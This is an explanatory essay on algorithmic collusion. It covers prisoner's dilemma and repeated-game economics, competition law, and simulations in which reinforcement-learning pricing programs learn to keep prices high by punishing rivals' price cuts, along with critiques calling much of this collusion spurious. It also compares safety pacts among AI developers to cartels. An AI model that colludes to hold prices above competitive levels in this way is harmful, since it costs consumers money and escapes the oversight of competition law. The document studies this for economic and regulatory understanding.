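# Algorithmic collusion, and how to tell harmful from beneficial coordination among AI developers

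## What do collusion and coordination mean?

Economists and lawyers use the term "algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise when rival sellers let computer programs set their prices and the programs stop competing with each other. Many of these programs learn by trial and error. The seller sets a goal, usually profit, and the program tries different prices and comes to favour those that earned more. Two such programs can end up charging more than competition would allow without being instructed to and without exchanging messages. Competition law is hard to apply to such cases because legislators wrote it with human conspirators in mind.

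Some frontier developers (companies building AI models at or near the highest level of capability) have almost the opposite worry. They fear that they compete too hard, and that rivalry pushes them to release systems before anyone has made them safe. They have begun to discuss safety coordination, meaning joint action to reduce risks to the public, from sharing warnings to delaying models together. But an agreement among rivals to slow down also looks like a cartel. Telling the two apart takes some economics, which is easiest to explain with the example of a shop.

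### Competitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two booksellers stock the same book, pay $10 a copy for it, and face shoppers who buy from whichever shop is cheaper. At a price of P dollars, shoppers buy 40 − P copies a day. If one shop charges $20, the other can charge $19 and take every customer, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge $10. This is the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its price while its rivals keep theirs. Where products differ or shoppers have a favourite shop, the competitive price can be somewhat above cost without the sellers cooperating.

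If one owner ran both shops, neither would undercut the other. The owner would charge $25, sell 15 copies a day instead of 30, and earn $225 a day instead of nothing. Here $25 is the monopoly price, the price that gives the sellers the highest combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, but sellers acting together have no reason to charge more than the monopoly price.

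Collusion is conduct by which rivals keep prices above the competitive level, or output or quality below it, and sustain this through how they respond to one another. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a firm that successfully lobbies the government for a minimum price. Prices are then above the competitive level, but nobody has colluded, because the high price doesn't depend on how rivals respond to one another. For Harrington, firms collude when they follow strategies that reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. The same account also covers quality, capacity and investment, which makes it relevant to AI developers.

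A cartel is a group of rivals that have agreed to limit competition among themselves. In tacit collusion, rivals reach a similar result without agreeing or communicating. Understanding why collusion is hard helps explain how this is possible.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two robbers in separate cells, each offered the same deal by a prosecutor. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with this structure in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the prison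 story to explain it to psychologists.

Sellers face the same structure. In each period, each firm chooses either to hold back (keep its price high) or to defect (undercut). In the table, firm A's profit comes first.

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| **A defects** | 16, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A earns 16 by defecting and 10 by holding back. If B defects, A earns 4 by defecting and 2 by holding back. So A defects either way, B reasons identically, and each earns 4 when both could have earned 10. Only the order of the four payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns the most by defecting alone (16), less when both hold back (10), less still when both defect (4), and the least by holding back alone (2).

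For shoppers the dilemma is good news, since it is the reason competition works.

### Why repetition changes the answer

Booksellers set prices every day, and tomorrow's price can depend on what the rival did today. But repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both sellers know that the game ends after 100 rounds, then round 100 is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that real people play long games with a fixed end much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The argument still shows that a threat of punishment works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out.

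Suppose no round is known to be the last. Economists describe how much the future counts with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a dollar next period is worth δ dollars now. δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues. The simplest way to sustain restraint is a rule that the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) states the rule as follows: cooperate until anyone defects, then compete forever.

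If both firms follow that rule, a firm that holds back earns 10 in every period:

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

A firm that defects earns 16 once and 4 ever after:

16 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 16 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

Holding back pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ, or

δ ≥ (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5

The numerator is what a defector gains today. The denominator is the difference between the defector's payoff in that one good period and its payoff in each competitive period that follows. At δ = 0.9, holding back is worth 100 and defecting is worth 52. At δ = 0.3, holding back is worth about 14.3 and defecting about 17.7, so restraint breaks down.

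The threat also has to be believable. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets two conditions for retaliation: the defector must lose enough from it, and the other firms must find it in their interest to carry it out. Friedman's rule easily meets the second condition, because once a rival is going to compete forever, competing earns 4 and holding back earns 2. Some milder punishments also work. In this table, a single period of competition followed by a return to holding back is not enough to deter defection, because the defector gains 6 today and loses 6 tomorrow, and tomorrow counts for less. Two periods of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.62.

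A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. If δ reflects only the interest rate, this threshold corresponds to interest of 100 percent per period, and for a shop that reprices daily a period is a day. Impatience therefore rarely prevents collusion, and the number of firms matters more. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when n identical firms split the market equally, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. A third seller raises it from one half to two thirds, so at δ = 0.6 two firms could sustain even the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost.

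Secrecy makes collusion harder to sustain. If a rival needs two periods to notice defection in the example above, the defector collects 16 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.71. George Stigler made secret price cuts the central problem of collusion in 1964, and *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) builds on that point. It adds that although patient firms can sustain high prices, "always compete" is also a stable outcome, as are many others in between. The theory doesn't explain how firms settle on one of these outcomes, though the obvious way is to talk.

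### What lawyers mean by collusion

When economists ask whether firms collude, they want to know how the firms keep prices up, while lawyers want to know whether the firms agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Judges have interpreted those words to mean "agreement", which the Supreme Court has described as, among other things, a "meeting of minds". In practice, US courts almost always want evidence that the rivals communicated, so tacit collusion usually falls outside the prohibition even though each seller understands what the other is doing. Harrington describes a process in which firms communicate, communication lets them set up a scheme of rewards and punishments, and the scheme produces high prices. The offence lies in the first step. High prices are lawful, and so is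 collusion in the economist's sense, provided the firms got there without an unlawful agreement.

Judges drew the line there because tacit collusion is hard to remedy and hard to prove, not because they think it is harmless. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, called such pricing undesirable in 1988 but saw no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. As for proof, two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may be colluding, or the price of crude oil may have gone up. Settling the matter takes evidence beyond the prices themselves, such as a recorded phone call.

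Economists and lawyers use overlapping terms for collusion, and Green and colleagues translate between them by separating how a scheme starts from how it runs. If rivals keep communicating while the scheme runs, both professions call it explicit collusion. If they talk once to set it up and afterwards only watch each other's prices, economists still call it explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it "tacit agreement", a term whose legal standing is unsettled. If they never talk, economists call it "tacit collusion" and lawyers call it "tacit coordination", which is generally legal.

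Learning programs can fall into this gap between the economic and legal definitions of collusion. Two programs that use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation, need to observe only each other's prices. If they end up rewarding and punishing one another, their behavior has every element of collusion in the economic sense, even though there is no conversation for a prosecutor to present in court.

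### The same table with AI developers in it

The same numbers can describe two frontier AI developers. Holding back means testing a model thoroughly for safety and delaying it if it fails. Defecting means skipping some of that work and releasing sooner. Each developer earns 10 if both are careful, 16 if it alone cuts corners and takes the market, and 4 if both cut corners and share the accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. A careful developer whose rival cuts corners earns 2.

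People in and around the industry do describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the phrase in July, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety even when all of them would prefer to be more careful. It lists five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four are entries in the table: a high payoff from mutual restraint, a small loss for whoever holds back alone, a small gain for whoever defects alone, and a bad outcome when everyone defects. For instance, if the payoff from defecting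 alone falls from 16 to 14, the threshold for δ falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

AI developers can also make their own restraint depend on their rivals' restraint. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive something close to the repeated-game result from a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable; when it is intermediate, both racing and mutual restraint are stable; when it is high, only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide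 their progress for a while, just as secret price cuts make collusion harder to sustain in Stigler's account. The firms in the model don't need to care about anyone else to hold back, because a disaster would end their own profits.

This ordering of the real payoffs is a contestable assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn more in a single round than two who both play safe, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as risk builds up. On the experiment's figures, mutual safe play is worth 59 in total and mutual unsafe play is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so playing safe is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the ordering for a different reason,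 arguing that racing towards artificial general intelligence is not in a competitor's own interest. If so, there is less temptation to overcome. Still, a developer who believes the payoffs are roughly 16, 10, 4 and 2 faces the same choice as the bookseller.

The two dilemmas differ in how cooperation affects people outside the payoff table. If the booksellers cooperate, readers pay more and some go without the book, whereas cooperation among developers may benefit even people who never bought anything from them. Askell and colleagues compare an unsafe AI system to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. The prisoners' story also has an outsider, the public, which would rather the robbers confessed. The payoffs show only that both players gain from restraint, which is equally true of a price-fixing ring and of a pact to test dangerous systems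 properly.

A safety pact does not benefit everyone outside it. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself for the sake of safety. A joint slowdown that each company keeps up only while the others do could meet the economist's definition of collusion, because it holds output below the competitive level. If the companies agreed to it, it could also meet the lawyer's definition. But the same slowdown could prevent a catastrophe. The way rivals sustain their restraint and the fact that they agreed to it may therefore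 not separate a cartel from coordination that protects the public. The remaining questions are what does, and whether anyone can tell the two apart before the harm is done.

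## How do reinforcement-learning pricing agents come to charge high prices?

Much of the evidence that pricing programs can learn to collude comes from simulated markets. Researchers have two or more learning programs each set one seller's price repeatedly, over hundreds of thousands of periods. Unlike agents built on language models, these programs start with no information about demand, costs or cartels. They receive only market prices and their own profits, and are designed only to maximize those profits over time.

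### Q-learning step by step

The simplest of these programs use Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. In a pricing game, the state is usually the prices that all the sellers charged last period, and the action is the program's next price. Each cell holds a number, Q, that estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards.

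After each period the program updates a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

Here δ is the discount factor, as in the repeated game, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far new experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the old value is 5, the learning rate is 0.1, the profit is 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the highest value in the next state's row is 6. The estimate from the latest experience is 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7. The new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6.7 = 5.17, a tenth of the way from 5 to 6.7.

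The last term in the formula accounts for future profits. If a price cut earns a high profit today but regularly leads to a state in which every price earns little, the value in the cell for that price cut gradually falls. The table can therefore reflect a rival's habit of responding to price cuts with its own, even though the program contains no model of the rival.

The program picks a price at random with probability ε, so that it learns about prices it might otherwise never try. The rest of the time, it picks the price with the highest value in the row. In the experiments below by Calvano and colleagues, ε starts at 1 and declines as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets the speed. At β = 0.000004, ε falls to 0.5 after about 173,000 periods and to 0.01 after about 1.15 million.

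Under mild conditions, a single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment ends up with the best possible strategy. That guarantee does not extend to two programs learning at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it learns. Researchers cannot predict from theory which strategies the programs will settle on, or whether the programs will settle at all, so they run the simulation many times to find out.

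### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Their two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so a small price difference moves some shoppers but not all of them. A formula known as logit demand gives the share of shoppers who buy product 1 when the prices are p₁ and p₂:

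share₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 2 stands for each product's quality, the 4 for how sharply shoppers react to price, and the 1 for the option of buying neither product. If each unit costs $1 to supply, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. About 6 percent of shoppers buy neither product at the competitive price, and about 27 percent do at the monopoly price.

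Each program chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from about $1.43 to $1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one for each state, and 15 columns, one for each price it could choose, for a total of 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95, far above the roughly 0.4 needed for Friedman's rule of permanent punishment to sustain the monopoly price in this market.

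Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and covered a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed, in any state, for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs explored. The average at the midpoint of the grid was about 850,000 periods.

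To measure the outcome they used an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 percent if sellers earn what they would at the competitive price and 100 percent if they earn what a monopolist would. In this market, each seller's profit per shopper is about 22 cents under competition and about 34 cents under monopoly. The average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent across the grid. It was 85 percent at the setting the researchers examined most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), where each seller earned about 43 percent more than under competition.

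A score above zero is not by itself strong evidence of collusion. The 15 prices the programs could choose from did not include the exact competitive price, and two programs that both charged the nearest price above it would score about 12 percent. Random prices would score higher because they average well above the competitive price. Frick (2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*) puts their score at 40 percent. The programs of Calvano and colleagues scored far higher than both benchmarks.

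In just over a quarter of sessions, both programs settled on the same constant price. In more than a third, the two prices were constant but different, and in the rest, prices cycled, usually every two periods. In about half of sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only about 0.2 percent of their profits by not replying perfectly.

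### From random prices to high ones

The programs cannot learn to collude while they are still choosing mostly at random. As Frick explains, a rival that sets random prices doesn't punish a low price, so a program loses nothing later by undercutting it. As the programs choose at random less often, the rival's price depends more on what happened last period, and the program's table begins to reflect this. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits started to rise well before the tables had settled.

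Whether pricing programs learn to charge high prices depends on how they explore and what they learn from. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes simulations in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all. Frick notes that prices also tend to fall to the competitive level if programs use an economic model to work out what every other price would have earned, and update their estimates for those prices too. Ordinary Q-learning programs learn only about the price they charged. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a bound on the probability that such programs lock in high prices within a finite time.

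Calvano and colleagues also checked that their programs could compete when rivals had no way to sustain high prices. Programs with no memory cannot respond to a price cut, and these earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. Programs that put very little weight on future profits have little to lose from a rival's later response, and when the researchers lowered that weight, the discount factor, to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Contrary to theory, the gain then rose a little as they lowered the discount factor further. They attribute this rise to the discount factor's side effect on how quickly new experience displaces old. On the whole, though, high prices appeared where theory says rivals can sustain them.

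### The forced price cut

To see whether the programs punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled and then overrode one program for a single period. They set its price to whatever would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's price. The rival kept following the strategy it had learned, and the overridden program returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

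When both programs settled on the same price, the most common one was $1.78. From there, cutting to about $1.60 raises a seller's profit by about 10 percent for one period. In the next period, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, leaving both programs near $1.55, where each seller earns about a fifth less than before the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Overall, the seller that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits, and across all sessions more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

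Calvano and colleagues reject the explanation that prices fell only because the system was settling after a disturbance, since a small price cut drew the same response as a large one. The rival dropped to about $1.55 whether they lowered the other program's price from $1.78 to $1.74 or to $1.43. The program they had overridden also went down to about $1.55 as soon as it regained control, although its rival had charged $1.78 the period before. That would be a poor choice unless a price war was about to start, so its table must already have reflected one. Harsher responses were also associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76 across the grid of settings.

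The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever, as Friedman's rule does. While they are exploring, one of them soon cuts its price by chance, and a pair that punished forever would then be stuck at low prices. The pairs that emerged returned to their usual prices even when both had departed from them. In 92 percent of sessions, they did so from every one of the 225 possible states. A one-period memory is enough because last period's prices show how far the recovery has progressed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reproduces the response to a price cut but disputes that this response is what keeps prices high.

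### More sellers, unequal costs and changing demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in one respect at a time, keeping α and β fixed.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, smaller shocks | 80% |
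| Demand varies at random, larger shocks | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Extra sellers lowered the profit gain less than experiments with people would suggest. In early laboratory studies, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although some later studies found more of it. In theory, identical firms can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, so a discount factor of 0.95 allows collusion among as many as 20 firms. Part of the decline in profit gain occurred because the learning task grew. The table has 3,375 cells with two sellers, about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, so the programs visit each cell less often as sellers are added. When the researchers let three programs explore for longer, the profit gain rose to almost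 75 percent.

Unequal costs are supposed to make tacit collusion difficult, because firms must settle how to share the profits as well as how high to set the price. The programs managed both, but their prices favoured the high-cost seller, even though sellers maximise their joint profit when the low-cost one sells more.

Having a seller enter and leave the market weakened collusion the most. Even though each stay lasted 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, punishments became mild, many price cuts were profitable, and both programs played best replies in fewer than 10 percent of sessions. This matters because sellers enter and leave real markets. Calvano and colleagues tested each change separately, so the table doesn't show what would happen in a market with four unequal sellers and unstable demand.

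### Sellers that take turns

In those experiments both sellers set their prices at the same time, but in practice a seller often responds to a price its rival has already posted. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated two sellers that take turns, each keeping its price for two periods. Their products are identical, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each program chooses among seven prices based only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells.

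In 667 of 1,000 runs, each lasting 500,000 periods, the programs reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could have done better given the other's strategy. In 241 of those runs, they charged the full monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in these 241 runs, prices spiraled downward, and the seller that cut first lost more than it had gained. Prices then returned to the monopoly level in a single jump, whereas Calvano and colleagues saw a gradual climb.

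With 25 prices to choose from, these equilibria almost disappeared, but profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. In most runs, the programs undercut each other in small steps until one sharply raised its price and the undercutting began again. Petrol prices in some cities follow a similar cycle. Within a run, the same program always made the jump, and it earned less than its rival, which benefited from the higher prices without having to raise its own first. The program that jumped was not playing a best reply, so these high prices partly reflect its failure to find a better strategy.

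### Sellers that cannot see each other

Secrecy hinders collusion among people, so a regulator might try to prevent algorithmic collusion by hiding sellers' prices from their rivals. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested whether secrecy stops Q-learning programs from colluding. In their simulated market, the programs choose how much to produce, and the price is a demand level, randomly 290 or 310, minus their combined output. The programs observe only last period's price, so when it is low they often cannot tell whether the rival produced too much or demand was weak.

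At the average demand level of 300, each seller produces 100 units and earns 10,000 under competition. If both cut back to 75 units, each earns 11,250. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs captured about 76 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 84 percent when demand was constant and each program could see the other's output. Some of that difference comes from the changing demand itself, and they estimate that hiding the rival's output accounts for about 9 percentage points. With much larger demand swings, from 250 to 350, hiding it lowered the share by about 17 points, but the programs still captured 72 percent.

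The programs produced more when the price was low, whatever the cause, so weak demand could start a price war even when both sellers had restricted their output. If they had ignored low prices, either one could have overproduced without being punished, because the resulting price drop could have been due to weak demand. They produced more the further the price had fallen and cut back as it recovered, so the punishment ended without either program needing a record of when it began. In this simulation, at least, hiding rivals' actions weakened collusion but did not prevent it.

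### How long learning takes

If sellers changed their prices every hour, 850,000 periods would last almost a century. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing software.

A firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) trains its Q-learning programs against copies of themselves because learning in a live market would be too slow. Training in advance shortens later learning, but a program that has learned to collude with one partner will not necessarily collude with a new one right away. When Calvano and colleagues shuffled their trained pairs, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered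 quickly, though not quite to its old level, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Q-learning is slow partly because it learns about each price separately, so an observation at $1.78 doesn't change its estimate for $1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Changing those numbers after one observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. Calvano and colleagues suggested that such methods might learn faster, and many people worried that more capable programs would also collude more.

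Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite when they compared table-based Q-learning with two deep methods in the same kind of logit market with 15 prices. The deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the Q values, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price. Over 20 runs of each method, the profit gain was around 0.6 for table-based Q-learning, about 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO.

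Deep learning did not guarantee competitive prices in the other markets. When products were identical, DQN's profit gain was about 0.3, while PPO's stayed near 0. When sellers also had limited capacity, both algorithms had profit gains of about 0.3. All of these are lower than the table-based programs' 0.5.

Deng and colleagues also trained table-based programs to charge high prices, switched off their learning, and matched each with a deep-learning program starting from scratch. In the logit market, the table-based program kept its price at around $1.75 to $1.80, while the deep-learning program settled near $1.60 and earned more than half of the monopoly profit. The table-based program had clearly responded competitively to a price cut in the forced-cut test, but this response did not stop a rival it had never trained with from profitably undercutting it.

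Frick tried another deep method, soft actor-critic, in which one network sets prices and a second estimates how much they will earn. The method explores more where its estimates are less certain, and it can charge any price within a range. Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly prices. The profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. That average is higher than Deng and colleagues found for deep methods in this type of market, but much lower than for Q-learning. It is also below the 40 percent that random pricing would produce.

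Frick repeated the forced price cut and found that it was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. In those cases the rival punished the cut for one period, and prices then gradually rose again. In one simulation that Frick examined in detail, the programs returned to high prices after a small cut but settled close to the competitive price after a large one. When a cut was profitable, the gain was usually on the order of hundredths of a percent. The 36 percent figure alone is weak evidence of punishment, because after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

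These results show that collusion can emerge about twenty times faster than Calvano and colleagues found, but less reliably. They do not show that more advanced programs consistently collude more or consistently collude less. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also reports prices resembling collusion from more capable learning programs, and attributes them mainly to the reward function, the formula for what a program tries to maximise.

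The same algorithm, PPO, has produced very different results in different studies. Deng and colleagues found that it priced almost competitively in the logit market, while Frick reports that it reached a profit gain above 80 percent within about 5,000 periods. Deng and colleagues ran it for 100,000 periods and restricted it to 15 prices, but neither they nor Frick tested which differences in design were responsible. In Frick's simulations, PPO reached those profits by charging high prices regardless of what its rival did, not by learning to punish price cuts.

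## Is what these agents learn really collusion?

A pricing program may keep its price high because it has learned that rivals would retaliate against a cut and make it unprofitable, or because it has failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. Critics of the simulations argue that much of the collusion in them is spurious, or that it arises only under settings no firm would use.

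### The price cut the programs never found

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studies how high prices can arise without punishment, using a simulated market in which punishment is impossible. The sellers' pricing programs can't punish each other because they keep no record of past prices and give no weight to future profits. Two sellers offer identical products that cost $2 to supply, and the seller with the lower price makes the sale. Buyers will pay up to $10, so the monopoly price is $10, while competition should bring the price down to $2.13 or less.

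Asker and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning, which they call asynchronous, with synchronous learning, in which a program also updates its estimates for the prices it didn't charge. In 100 runs, every pair of synchronous programs settled at $2.13, after about 105 periods. The asynchronous programs took up to 4,600 periods to settle, at a median price of $8.34 and never below $5.06.

The asynchronous programs got stuck because of how they explored. They always charged the price with the highest estimate, but every estimate started between 10 and 20, more than any price could earn. Each price therefore earned less than its estimate, so the estimate fell and the program moved on to another price. In one run, both sellers arrived at $8.89, where they split the market and earned about $3.45 each. By then their estimates for all other prices had fallen below that. Cutting to $8.79 would have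 earned about $6.79, but the rival had often been cheaper when the program tried that price before, so its estimate was low and the program never tried it again.

Most of the problem went away when Asker and colleagues gave the asynchronous program one fact about economics, that a seller cannot sell more by charging more, and let it correct any estimate that was inconsistent with this. Prices then settled between $2.03 and $3.84. Adding sellers also helped. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 71.5 percent with three asynchronous sellers to about 12 percent with five and 0.1 percent with ten.

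Asker and colleagues then gave the programs a memory of last period's prices and a discount factor of 0.95, which made punishment possible. The competitive price in this version is at most about $2.51, because the programs had fewer prices to choose from.

| What the program learns from | Price when future profits don't count | Median price when they do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | $8.34 (median) | $10.00 |
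| That price, plus the fact that demand falls as price rises | $2.03 to $3.84 (range) | $7.50 |
| Every possible price | $2.13 (all runs) | $6.25 |

This table has evidence for both sides. Better learning lowered prices in both versions of the market, but it no longer restored competition when the programs were patient. Asker and colleagues show that one source of the remaining markup works like Friedman's rule, because a price cut leads to a state with lower expected profits. However, asynchronous programs that remembered past prices but ignored future profits reached a median price of $8.75. Most of the gap between the competitive price and $10 in this market was therefore present even when the threat of punishment could not affect the programs' choices.

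### Estimates that move together

Two programs that learn independently can still make the same mistake at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this happens in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and split equally between them. If g is 1.8, each player gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other ends up with $3.80. Each player does better by keeping the money whatever the other does, so Q-learning programs with no memory of past play should learn to keep it.

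In simulations with a high g, the programs invested most of the time. While both are investing, an occasional random defection earns $3.80, so the estimate for defecting rises until one program switches. The other soon switches too, since investing alone pays badly. Both now earn $2 a round, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly because the programs update it almost every round. They rarely try investing, so the estimate for investing still reflects the rounds in which both invested. Before long it is the higher of the two again, and both programs return to investing. Neither program has a record of what the other did, so neither is responding to it, even though the pattern resembles a price war followed by reconciliation.

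Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", and prove that it can also sustain high prices in a market like that of Asker and colleagues. More exploration prevents it, but the amount needed can be large. In their approximation, with both programs starting from the same estimates, the programs always learn to defect if the share of rounds in which they choose at random is at least

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

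For g = 1.8, this rate is two thirds. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. A more practical fix is to update the estimates for all actions at the same speed, as synchronous learning does, so that none goes out of date while the others change.

Experiments can also become linked when sellers ignore one another entirely. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied programs that each treat their seller as a monopolist and put any effect of the rival's price down to chance. The programs use a method called the upper confidence bound, which gives each price a score and always charges the price with the highest one. In its basic form the score is

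average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the program has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices that the program has seldom tried.

In the main simulation, each seller's sales equal 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. The competitive price is $0.40 and the monopoly price is $0.80. A seller that raises its price by 10 cents alone loses 0.09 units of sales, but if the rival happens to raise its price by 10 cents too, it loses only 0.03. A program that runs its price experiments at the same moments as its rival will therefore estimate that it loses few sales by raising its price.

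Whether the two programs' experiments coincided depended on how much profits varied by chance. When profits varied a lot, the programs' records soon differed, so they experimented independently and prices settled at around $0.40. When profits varied little, the programs moved together and reached prices statistically indistinguishable from $0.80. Hansen and colleagues prove that with only two possible prices and no random variation, the programs always end up charging the high price almost all the time. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods, after which both have identical records. Since the method uses chance only to break ties, they make identical choices from then on. They can then compare only "both high" with "both low", so they never learn what undercutting would earn.

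When Hansen and colleagues replaced this method with one that charges a random price 1 percent of the time, prices were competitive at every level of noise. But sellers that choose prices at random do not always experiment independently. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives the example of two sellers who each charge a high price with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd ones. Suppose that a seller earns 1 if only it charges the low price, 0.9 if both charge the high price, 0.2 if both charge the low price, and nothing if only it charges the high price. Because the sellers tend to charge the low price in the same periods, each earns about 0.74 on average when it charges the high price and 0.62 when it charges the low one. The high price therefore appears better, even though the low price earns more whichever price the rival charges.

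### The reply: explore at random

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also attribute apparent collusion to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication. In their simulations, programs that operated batteries, buying and selling stored electricity, quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive.

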